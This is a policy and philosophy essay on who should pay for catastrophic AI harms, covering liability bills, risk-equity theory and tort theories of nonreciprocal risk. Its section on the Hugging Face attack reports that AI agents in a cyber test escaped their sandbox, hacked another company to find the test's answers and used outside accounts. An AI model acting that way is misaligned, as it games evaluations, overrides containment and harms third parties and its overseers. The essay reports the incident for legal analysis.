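The clearest attempt to limit liability for catastrophes was an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026. According to a WIRED article that SoylentNews quotes at length, the bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, provided the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. OpenAI argued that such rules reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology, and spare companies a patchwork of state laws.

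Under the bill, a developer that was merely careless and had its reports in order would have owed damages for an accident that badly injured 99 people but not for one that badly injured 100. This shield would have mattered less for a $50 trillion loss, of which victims could collect at most 2% even without it, than for losses between $1 billion and several hundred billion dollars, which a large company could pay. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the bill, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability, though an advocacy group's wording may have raised that figure.

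SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to report on the risks of their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Other measures extend liability or limit the defences available. A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. In early October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither was close to becoming law. The European Union dropped a planned directive on AI liability, but its revised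 rules on defective products cover software, and member states must apply them from December 9, 2026.

These measures make it easier to win a case. They do nothing about a defendant that can't pay.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced for the purpose. The agents found an unknown software flaw and used it to get out of the closed test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports an estimate from the research organisation METR that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's own technical report, which says the company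 had missed several warning signs, so it could have taken more care at the time.

Hugging Face bore the first losses. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild the compromised machines and replace stolen credentials, and it brought in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial AI models it first tried for analysing the attack would not process the attackers' commands, so it ran an open model on its own hardware. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The site has more than 18 million users, according to Nvidia. If a tenth of them spent ten minutes on this, they lost 300,000 hours, for which nobody will claim compensation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

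OpenAI also bore some of the burden. It tightened its controls, which slowed its research, isolated the unreleased model involved and hired outside investigators. It helped Hugging Face with the investigation and gave it access to a programme that lets defenders use its models' cyber capabilities. Its announcement does not mention any payment to Hugging Face.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help his company's community build defences. That is more a contribution to future security than compensation for past losses, and it equals about 18 hours of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate. *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) covers a CNN interview in which Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI and said his company of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the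 will to sue. Neither company seems to have announced a payment since.

OpenAI was not judgment-proof in this case, since the loss was small for a company of its size. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, and OpenAI had admitted the attack, yet Hugging Face still bore the loss apart from the help in kind. Other victims may be more likely to sue, because Hugging Face had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI that a bereaved family would not have. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, any claim against OpenAI will belong to a company that has agreed to invest in OpenAI, which makes a suit even less likely.

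The lawsuit that did follow came from a third party, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents and that pushing the harm of unsafe decisions onto others is an unfair business practice. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, which would work before the harm and so wouldn't depend on how much OpenAI could pay afterwards. But the law under which the group sued offers private plaintiffs no damages, so even a complete victory would leave Hugging Face and its users with the costs they already have.

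## Why an equal risk can still be unfair

If there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction, a founder in San Francisco and a farmer in Malawi both face a 1% chance of dying from it. Researchers who study the fairness of public risks have mostly asked how evenly a risk is spread across people. By that standard, the risk of extinction is close to perfectly fair, because everyone bears it equally. So Häggström's complaint about companies that gamble with everyone's lives is either mistaken or about something other than how the risk is spread.

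In decisions about public risk, risk equity is a preference for spreading the risk of death evenly across people when the expected number of deaths is fixed. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once, even when the expected number is the same.

### Keeney's theorem

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these preferences conflict. Two people are enough to see why. Let u(d) be the value society puts on d deaths, with u(0) = 0 and negative values for one death or two. The two people have independent chances of dying, p₁ and p₂. Exactly one of them dies with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, and both die with probability p₁p₂, so the expected value is

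(p₁ + p₂)u(1) + p₁p₂[u(2) − 2u(1)]

Moving risk from one person to the other doesn't change p₁ + p₂. It changes only the product p₁p₂, which is largest when the risks are equal. Equalising the risks therefore helps only if the bracket is positive, which means that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one.

Suppose one death scores −1, and the choice is between exposing one person to a 2% risk of death and exposing two people to independent risks of 1% each. The first option has an expected value of −0.02. If two deaths score −1.8, the second option is slightly better, at −0.01998. If they score −2.5, it is slightly worse, at −0.02005. So anyone who thinks losing two people together is more than twice as bad as losing one should prefer to put the whole 2% on one person. Spreading risk fairly can therefore conflict with protecting against disasters.

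### When risks are linked

Keeney assumed that the risks were independent, which is rarely true of catastrophes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, dropped that assumption. The formula stays the same except that the actual probability of both people dying replaces p₁p₂, and this probability depends on how the risks are linked. All four arrangements below have the same expected number of deaths, 0.02:

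| Risks to the two people | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0 | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| 1% each, independent | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 1% each, never both | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| 1% each, always both or neither | 99% | 0 | 1% |

When risks are correlated, equalising them doesn't have to make disasters worse. For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that equalising makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic exactly when it raises the chance that both die. It always raises that chance if the correlation between the risks stays the same or rises, but it can lower the chance if the correlation falls. In one of their examples, two people have independent risks of 50% and 25%, so both die with probability 12.5%. If a policy gives each of them a 37.5% risk and brings the correlation below −1/15, the chance that both die falls, and the new arrangement is both more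 equal and less catastrophic.

Technology can also have the opposite effect. A better navigation system for cars, for example, evens out the differences between good and bad drivers, but one software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. Hospitals that all rely on the same AI model would face a similar risk.

The bottom row of the table is a common-fate risk, which harms either everyone exposed or no one. Bernard and colleagues show that for any number of people with given individual risks, linking their risks this way produces the most catastrophic distribution possible. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore perfectly equal and also as catastrophic as a 1% risk can be.

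If each of eight billion people instead had an independent 1% chance of dying, individual risks would be the same as before, but about 80 million people would almost certainly die. Someone with strong catastrophe aversion would choose those deaths over a 1% chance of extinction, while someone who considers each further death less bad than the last, as Keeney's version of equity requires, would choose the chance of extinction.

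The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, doubts that catastrophe aversion is very compelling on its own. He suspects that it appeals to people mainly because a disaster for one generation might prevent later ones from existing. Anyone who shares that worry can count future people directly, and then extinction is worse because more lives are lost.

### What people prefer

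In 1982, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reported that most participants preferred the certain death of one person, not yet identified, among N people to an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. This preference counts as catastrophe aversion. With a thousand people, it means giving up a 37% chance that nobody dies to avoid a 26% chance that two or more do.

But this doesn't show that they wanted an unequal spread of risk. If each of the N people is equally likely to be the victim, everyone has a risk of 1/N in both cases, and the choice is only about how many die together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) later reviewed studies from psychology, behavioural economics and decision science in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

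Some people may see value in a shared fate. *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots, so that two live and two die, or let everyone board, with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and kills all four. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way. Someone averse to catastrophes would draw lots, while someone who thinks it fairer for people to live or die together would let everyone board.

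Passengers who choose the crowded lifeboat accept the danger to save one another. An AI company that exposes everyone to a risk of extinction does so for a different reason, so the lifeboat example can't justify its actions. But a critic can't object that the company puts some people at greater risk than others, because everyone's risk is the same.

### Three kinds of equality

Equality of risk means everyone has the same chance of harm. Equality of outcome means everyone ends up equally well off once the uncertainty is over. Equality of net expected benefit means everyone's expected gain minus expected loss is the same.

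People can face equal risks and still end up with unequal outcomes. In an example that Fleurbaey takes from the economist Peter Diamond, someone can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin for it between Ann and Bob. The coin gives them equal chances, but one of them still gets everything. Looking only at each person's expected well-being can also miss a bad result. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that either helps the far north and south at the expense of the tropics or does the reverse. Everyone's expected well-being could stay the same because each person might win or lose, even though the world would be much worse off in both cases.

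Extinction would kill everyone, so any inequality of outcome has to come from the cases where things go well. Keeney's work mostly sets this inequality aside, because he defined the preference for equity for situations in which other things, such as people's benefits, are equal. In a companion paper of the same year, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, he noted that with projects such as power plants, a small group often runs the risk and a different group gets the benefits. AI differs in that everyone runs the risk of extinction, while a small group may get much of the benefit.

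### Two worlds with the same risk

Imagine 100 people who would each have 100 units of well-being without AI, and zero if they die. Developing AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them and otherwise adds 200 units in total, which could be split equally, with two units for each person, or go entirely to two people, who get 100 each.

| | Gains shared by all | Gains held by two |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of dying | 1% | 1% |
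| Average well-being if things go well | 102 | 102 |
| Expected well-being of the two | 100.98 | 198 |
| Expected well-being of the other 98 | 100.98 | 99 |

The risk of catastrophe and the average expected gain are the same in both worlds. When everyone shares the gains, each person expects to be better off by 0.98 units. When two people hold them, those two expect to gain 98 units each, and the other 98 people expect to lose one unit each. For those 98 people, the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which expected gain equals expected loss, is zero.

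A concern for equal outcomes doesn't fully capture what is wrong with the second world. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, the philosopher Luc Bovens scores an unequal distribution by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. For moderate aversion to inequality, this is the square of the average of the square roots of people's well-being. If things go well, the world where two people hold the gains scores 101.7, compared with 102 for the shared world. Including the 1% risk of extinction lowers its score to 100.6, which is still better than the 100 units without AI. So a person who moderately dislikes inequality would go ahead, although 98 of 100 people expect to lose. Changing the parameter in Bovens' formula from ½ to 2, which represents a much stronger dislike of inequality, lowers the score with the risk included to exactly 100, the same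 as without AI.

Applying the formula to expectations or to outcomes gives the same result here, because the risk reduces everyone's prospects by the same 1%. Whether the risk is fair depends on who gains.

The example's assumptions favor the second world, since extra money adds less to the well-being of people who already have plenty. If the two winners each gained only 10 units of well-being, average expected well-being would fall to 99.2, and even someone who didn't care about distribution would reject the project.

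Children also stand to lose the most from an equal risk of death, since they have the most years left. Net expected benefit accounts for this, because a child needs a larger gain to offset the same risk.

### Who decides

Now suppose that everyone shares the gains but one of the 100 people decides alone, without asking the others. Each person still expects to gain 0.98 units, but that figure depends on the decision-maker's estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects to end up with 91.8 units, a loss of more than eight. Estimates of the risk from AI vary this much, so a company can sincerely believe that everyone gains while many of the people exposed have reason to think they lose.

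People also differ in how much risk they would accept, even when they agree on the odds. Bovens discusses a study which found that mothers who weren't doctors were more likely to have an unplanned caesarean than mothers who were. One explanation is that obstetricians let other doctors decide for themselves but take fewer risks on behalf of everyone else, because a good person finds it harder to accept a loss when the welfare at risk was someone else's. Bovens admits that the reason may be money instead, since the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary. Even if money is the reason, extra caution seems a reasonable norm for anyone who decides on risks for strangers, and it would apply all the more to a founder who risks eight billion lives and stands to gain more than almost anyone else.

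Fleurbaey would disagree with part of this. If a risk leaves everyone equally well off whatever happens, he thinks decisions should follow people's own expected well-being, because extra caution would override their preferences without preventing any inequality. In the shared world, a well-informed and impartial decision-maker could therefore take the risk. The argument gives less support to an AI company, which isn't impartial and doesn't know what everyone would accept.

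If extinction really threatens everyone equally, its unfairness has to lie in the division of the benefits or in control over the decision.

### Smaller catastrophes

A pandemic or a long power cut doesn't threaten everyone equally, so the ordinary concern for risk equity applies again. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in the Lancet in 2006 that a flu like the one in 1918 would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. If deaths from an engineered virus followed the same pattern, a person in a developing country would be four to five times as likely to die as a person in a rich one. The frontier AI companies, and most of the people who profit from them, are in rich countries.

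Equalising this risk is not enough. If rich countries threw away their vaccines, the risks would be more equal but nobody would be safer. Risk should be reduced as well as shared, so it makes sense to ask first whether the activity is justified, given the size and spread of the danger. If it is, those left with more of the risk have a claim to be asked for their consent and to receive extra protection or compensation.

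The line between smaller catastrophes and extinction may not be sharp either. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by very advanced AI with smaller, connected disruptions that accumulate and gradually cross critical thresholds. In the gradual case, people with the weakest hospitals, banks and governments would probably suffer for years before the danger reached everyone.

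### The argument of "AI and the falling sky"

Some critics think the focus on extinction is itself unfair to people whom AI already harms. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors make this case in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). The title refers to the story of an animal that mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede.

Jecker and her co-authors begin with who is raising the alarm. Technology leaders profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. They cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country appeared. They add that much of the concern comes from longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and that this view can draw money and attention away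 from people who are badly off today.

Jecker and her co-authors then list harms that get less attention when the focus is on extinction. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. About 90% of people in Mozambique have no internet access, so the average household there produces no digital data, while an American household can produce a data point every six seconds. AI systems may work badly for people missing from the data, who also miss many of the benefits. Jecker and her co-authors want to take the risk of extinction seriously alongside these harms and to share both the risks and the benefits of AI fairly, with special attention to disadvantaged groups.

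An accompanying blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), suggests that ethical criticism of AI should start with the concentration of power in large technology companies. Someone mainly worried about extinction could agree, because the same few companies decide how much risk everyone faces.

Their case against longtermism weakens the concern about extinction less than it may seem to. They argue that nobody is wronged by never coming to exist, but extinction would kill the eight billion people who already exist, the only people the two-world example counted. They also treat AI's great benefits, and dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, as at least as likely as extinction from AI, without giving estimates for any of them.

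In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's current harms. DIZH, a digitalization programme of Zurich's universities, reports that more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and that they remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings.

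This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose time and money are limited, and no evidence about opinion in countries like Mozambique. A parliament that will pass only one AI law in a decade may have to choose between preventing extinction and regulating hiring software, even if its voters worry about both.

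## Unreciprocated risk and the duty of those who profit

A founder in San Francisco and a farmer in Malawi face the same chance of dying from AI, but only the founder helps create the danger. One theory based on this difference comes from tort law, which determines when people must pay for injuring others. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that compensation should depend on the risks people impose on each other, whatever the activity is worth to society.

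### Fletcher's rule

Under George Fletcher's rule, injured people have a right to compensation if the injury came from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from any risk they impose in return. People who put each other at roughly the same risk generally owe each other no compensation for the resulting injuries. If a plane crashes into a house, the pilot owes the householder compensation, because houses pose no danger to planes. If two planes collide, neither pilot owes the other compensation unless one of them flew carelessly.

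Fletcher applied the rule to two old court cases. In Rylands v. Fletcher (the shared name is a coincidence), an English landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the landowner pay, even though only his contractors had been careless. Fletcher argued that this was because the miners had done nothing to endanger the landowner on that scale. He thought the landowner should have owed nothing if the district had been full of mills, dams and reservoirs, where anyone might flood anyone else.

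In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that he was right to stay, since putting out to sea would have been foolhardy, but the shipowner still had to pay. Fletcher attributes this to the dock posing no comparable danger to the ship. Two ships tied to the same buoy would have posed equal risks to each other.

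Whether a risk is normal depends on the group. Most households have pets or children that might damage a neighbour's property, so those risks cancel out, but someone who brings an unruly horse into a city imposes a greater risk than the neighbours do. Drivers all endanger one another, so a driver owes other drivers compensation only for driving worse than the rest.

Fletcher modelled the principle behind the rule on John Rawls's theory of justice. Under this principle, everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, and compensation makes up for security that somebody else took away. He contrasted this with a test of reasonableness that American courts had come to prefer, under which victims get nothing if the activity did society more good than harm. Under that test, a company that floats logs to its mill, knowing that this may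 flood farms downstream, can leave the farmers with the loss if the timber is valuable enough. Fletcher asked why the lumber industry should prosper at the farmers' expense.

The frontier AI project with a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion pandemic has an expected loss of $500 billion, which is less than the $4.4 trillion that users gain in one version of the example. In that version, if the pandemic came, the company would owe the victims nothing under the test of reasonableness but the full $50 trillion under Fletcher's rule.

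### What a non-user imposes on a developer

People who use no AI do impose some risks on the people who build it, for example by driving or passing on infections. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. With some 240 million drivers and 335 million inhabitants, the average driver has roughly a one in two trillion chance of killing any particular person, such as the founder, in a given year. A company whose work carries a 1% chance of extinction imposes on that driver a risk about 20 billion times as large. The farmer in Malawi imposes even less risk on the founder than the driver does.

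The result is the same if the company is compared with all the country's drivers, which may seem fairer than comparing it with one. Their combined risk to the founder is about one in 8,000 a year, one-eightieth of the company's 1%, and the founder adds to the risk on the roads by driving too.

The comparison also holds if AI is much less dangerous than people like Häggström believe. A one in a million chance of extinction would still be two million times the risk a single driver imposes on the founder. Anyone who thinks there is no risk can reject the conclusion, but it is the same whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

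### The argument in steps

The case that frontier AI development is nonreciprocal runs like this:

1. Building frontier AI creates some risk of catastrophe for people who take no part in it.
2. Those people impose no risk of similar size or kind on the developers.
3. Anyone who harms another person through a nonreciprocal risk owes compensation, unless they have an excuse.
4. The developers have no excuse.
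5. So if a catastrophe follows, the developers owe compensation to the people who took no part.

Legal scholars have made versions of this argument. Lior's *The AI Accident Network* applies Fletcher's rule to harm from AI in general. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, activities the law treats as so dangerous that people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Weil was the exception in a field that had largely ignored catastrophic losses.

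The argument doesn't apply to every product that uses AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms because AI activities differ as much as human ones do. An AI-enabled treadmill, for instance, is not very dangerous. Selling one imposes about as much risk on the neighbours as selling a bicycle, so the second premise fails for treadmills even if it holds for frontier models.

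The fourth premise is easier to dispute. Fletcher recognised two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. A court excused a New York cab driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, although the cab endangered a crowd of pedestrians. In another case, a man honked his horn to warn a tug in dense fog, and the captain mistook the sound for an agreed signal and ran aground. The man was not liable, because he couldn't have known about the signal.

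AI companies sometimes argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. This somewhat resembles the cab driver's excuse, but the founders chose to enter the race, while the driver did not choose to be in a cab with a gunman. A company such as Anthropic, which has warned its own investors of existential risks, would also find it hard to plead ignorance. Fletcher made the same point about blasters and crop sprayers, who usually know the dangers of their work.

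Still, a company might foresee disaster in general but not the way it came about. Fletcher discusses a Utah case in which blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The farmer lost because nobody could have expected this. If an AI system caused harm in an equally unexpected way, the company might have an excuse. In Fletcher's theory, the victims would still have a claim to compensation, but not from the company, and he suggested that they might get priority in a public insurance scheme.

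### Users, rivals and citizens

A paying user helps fund the danger. A year's subscription at $20 a month is about one 340-millionth of Anthropic's annualized revenue. If responsibility were divided in proportion to revenue, and a year of the company's work carried a 1% chance of extinction, the user would impose a risk of about one in 34 billion on everyone else. That is far too small to offset the 1% risk the company imposes, so the user still has a claim against the company.

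But the user also imposes that risk on the farmer, who imposes no comparable risk in return. Fletcher saw the same relation between motorists and pedestrians. When a California court let bystanders sue the manufacturer of a defective car, he noted that motorists would pay for this liability through higher prices. He thought this fair because motoring as a whole endangers pedestrians far more than pedestrians endanger motorists. By the same reasoning, AI users should pay enough for their subscriptions to cover the harm that AI does to people who don't use it.

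An AI researcher at a rival company is like the pilot of the other plane. Both companies create similar risks for each other, so neither owes the other's staff anything unless it was more careless than such companies normally are. Fletcher allows that even careless drivers may pose equal risks to one another. The awkward consequence is that if every company cut its testing in half, none would have a claim against the others, though outsiders still would.

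Whether a citizen of a state racing to build AI can claim compensation depends on whether the citizen or the state counts as the risk-taker. Two governments racing each other are like the two pilots, so neither could ask the other for compensation. But most of their citizens have one vote among many millions or no vote, and some oppose the race or are young children. Fletcher justified his rule by arguing that people who take part in a dangerous activity waive some of their own security in return. A child in Ohio has waived nothing, so the child's claim against a Chinese developer should be as strong as the Malawian farmer's.

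Fletcher knew such cases were a weak point. He asked whether everyone in the community has to spray crops before the risk is reciprocal, or only half, and offered no rule for deciding.

### Hurd's objections

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship, but in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) she judges its thesis "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent".

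She argues first that the theory doesn't fit the law it claims to explain. If the wrong is taking away someone's equal security, it happens as soon as the risk begins. Somebody who keeps an ocelot imposes an unequal risk on others from the day it arrives, even if it never gets out and mauls a child. The theory therefore implies that people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms", but courts award compensation only for harm. Such a tax would also be unworkable. To find out whether the owner of a pit bull owes anything to a neighbour who keeps only goldfish, one would have to add up the risks from the neighbour's tractor, pond and store of poison.

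Hurd offers this as a reason to reject the theory. For extinction it looks more like a point in the theory's favour, because nobody could sue afterwards, so people could only be paid for being exposed to the risk. Adding up the two sides is also easier when there is almost nothing on the farmer's side.

Her conceptual objection is that nobody has a principled way to sort risks into kinds. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. If they are even because both create "risks from above", then golfers and pigeon keepers are even with them too. She adds that probabilities depend on what people know, so any comparison of risks needs a point of view, and she doubts that anyone can justify choosing one.

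This is a strong objection to the theory as a general account of tort law. It is weaker for frontier AI, where any plausible way of grouping the risks gives the same answer. The choice of viewpoint also matters less than usual, because Amodei's own estimate of the danger is so high that even from his point of view, the farmer imposes far less risk than the company does. The choice would matter for a developer who sincerely believes the risk is zero.

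Hurd's deeper, moral objection is that if a safe hangs over you but never falls, and you never find out, you have lost nothing and nobody has wronged you. She would accept that the person who hung it may be culpable, and that the criminal law may punish reckless behaviour, but she thinks tort law has nothing to put right. By that standard, a taxi driver who jumped the bridge without asking and landed safely would not have wronged passengers who slept through it. Many people will disagree, but even those who side with Hurd can want the driver off the road. Whether to stop someone from imposing a risk is the more important question while the risk is still in the future.

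### Who could have avoided it and who gained

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, found no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's rule in fairness, standing or causation. He argued that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits.

Suppose a pilot flies medicine to a remote village for free, and one day the plane crashes into a house. Fletcher's rule makes the pilot pay because the risk is nonreciprocal. But the villagers got all the benefit, so it seems fairer for them to share the loss, or for whoever funds the flights to cover it.

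Slavny later turned these considerations into two principles, described in *Making Up for What?*, Fornaroli's review of Slavny's 2023 book. The Benefit Principle makes people bear the cost of harm in proportion to what they gain from the activity that caused it. The Avoidance Principle puts the cost on whoever could have avoided the risk more cheaply. Slavny defends both as matters of fairness and intends them to distribute the burdens and benefits of risky activity while taking people's choices into account.

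For the developer and the farmer, these principles and Fletcher's rule lead to the same conclusion. The developer gains far more and could have built something safer, while the farmer could have done nothing. The two approaches differ for investors. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no vote, and it is unclear whether Fletcher would say that they impose the risk, but they clearly owe a share under the Benefit Principle.

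The Benefit Principle could also leave developers owing little. If they keep 2.2% of the value they create, as the innovators in Nordhaus's data did, they would owe 2.2% of the loss under this principle alone. For the $50 trillion pandemic that is $1.1 trillion, and users and everyone else who gained would owe the rest. The Avoidance Principle would shift more of the loss to developers, because a user can't make the model safer by canceling a subscription. Fornaroli wonders why Slavny didn't add a third principle, under which those with the most money pay. For a loss this large, rich governments would then owe a share, whatever their part in causing it.

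### Keating's alternative

The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997) that a business should bear the accident costs of its activity, even when it has taken proper care, and spread them among the people who benefit. Its owners would pay through lower profits and its customers through higher prices.

Keating thinks Fletcher's rule suits a world of isolated accidents, where the whole loss has to fall on either the person who caused it or the person who suffered it. A large enterprise causes accidents predictably and can divide the cost among millions of people. Fletcher had objected that spreading losses concerns the distribution of wealth and so has no place in deciding what one person owes another. Keating agrees that liability must depend on what people have done, but he argues that an enterprise that takes the benefits of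 a risk and leaves others with the injuries has done something unfair.

Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, argues more generally that burdens should be in proportion to benefits. It is unfair to push the costs of an activity onto people who take no part in it, and also unfair to leave those costs with a few unlucky participants when many people gain. A paying user hurt by an AI system therefore has a claim too, even though that user benefits from AI.

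Keating's favourite illustration is a 1963 incident in a Brooklyn drydock. Seaman Lane came back drunk from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship under repair there and, for no known reason, turned three wheels that flooded the dock. The ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The lower court made the government pay on grounds of efficiency. On appeal, Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, since the dock's owner was better placed to prevent them by putting locks on the valves. He still held the government liable, because damage by returning sailors was characteristic of its activity. The government would have owed nothing if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

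On a pure efficiency view, the best rule is the one with the lowest total cost of accidents and precautions. If a safety measure costs $10 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, the company should skip it, and whether it pays for the harm matters only if paying changes what people do. Keating would also let the company skip the measure, but would require it to pay for the injuries even if paying changed no one's behaviour. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, shares much of Keating's view but warns against overstating the contrast. Maximising wealth is only one way of judging rules by their results, and other such theories could accept parts of Keating's position.

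The attack on Hugging Face fits his account closely. A model breaking out of a hacking test and attacking another company is a characteristic accident of frontier AI, even if nobody foresaw how it would happen. OpenAI and, through prices, its customers should bear the cost, whether or not Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws more cheaply than OpenAI could have contained its agents.

### When the loss is too big to spread

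Keating's argument applies only when an enterprise can spread the costs, which a judgment-proof company cannot do. If all 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT shared the $50 trillion loss from the pandemic, each would owe about $42,000. Most of them pay nothing now, and many earn less than that over several years.

Collecting the expected loss of $500 billion in advance would take about $420 per user, but that fund would cover only 1% of the damage if the pandemic came. Car insurers can pay for every crash because they also collect from the many drivers who don't crash that year. There is no large pool of separate pandemic risks to spread the loss across.

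Keating's idea of fairness still applies when a company causes losses larger than it can pay, since it is no more acceptable to leave victims with a loss because it is huge. But the method of payment no longer works. One possible conclusion is that the company should owe only what it can pay, perhaps with public money on top. Another is that a company that can't cover the costs of an activity shouldn't run it, or should run it only on a scale where it can. The second seems closer to Keating's reasoning, because he treats it as reasonable to impose certain risks but unreasonable to refuse responsibility for the harm. From the victims' side, a company that can't meet that responsibility is hard to tell apart from one that refuses it.

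### Permission and payment

All these theories are mainly about who pays after harm. Their answers on whether a company may impose the risk at all are much thinner:

| | May the company impose the risk? | Who pays if harm follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Test of reasonableness | Yes, if society gains more than it loses | The victims, if society gained; otherwise the company |
| Fletcher | Yes, if the activity is useful enough | The company, unless it has an excuse |
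| Slavny | In some cases, only if it compensates those it harms | Those who gained from the activity and could have avoided the harm cheaply |
| Keating | Yes, if the risk is reasonable | The enterprise, and through it the owners and customers |

Fletcher said explicitly that losing one's equal security doesn't give a person the right to stop the activity. He thought society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and that compensation protects them without a ban. That works for plane crashes, but nobody could collect compensation after extinction. If people at risk also couldn't stop the project beforehand, their right to equal security would give them no protection. Fletcher's reason for ruling out a ban is that compensation can substitute for security, and that reason doesn't apply to extinction.

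Slavny argues that some conduct is permissible only if it comes with compensation. Fornaroli explains that, on this view, the more completely someone can make up for a harm, the easier it is to justify risking it. Karhu's *Non-Compensable Harms* discusses harms for which victims can't be fully compensated. Death is the plainest example. After a pandemic that killed five million people, a company could pay the bereaved families something, but it couldn't compensate the people who died.

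Read strictly, this condition would forbid any activity that might kill a stranger, including driving to work. Nearly everyone accepts that people may drive, so something other than a promise to pay must justify driving. AI developers would also need a justification other than a promise to pay, and they can't use the one drivers have, which is that most of the people drivers endanger also drive.

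## Risk as part of a fair social system

Sven Ove Hansson asked when one person may expose another to a risk at all. In 2003 he turned the usual defence of driving into a general principle, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) went through the reasoning again step by step.

### From a right to a system

Hansson assumes that everyone has a prima facie right against other people putting their health or property at risk. A prima facie right holds unless something stronger overrides it. He calls the question of what can override it the exemption problem.

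Hansson starts from the individual because adding up harms and benefits ignores who gets which. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. The factory could instead vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting would cause ten expected deaths and sending the repairman 0.9, so adding up the harms favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

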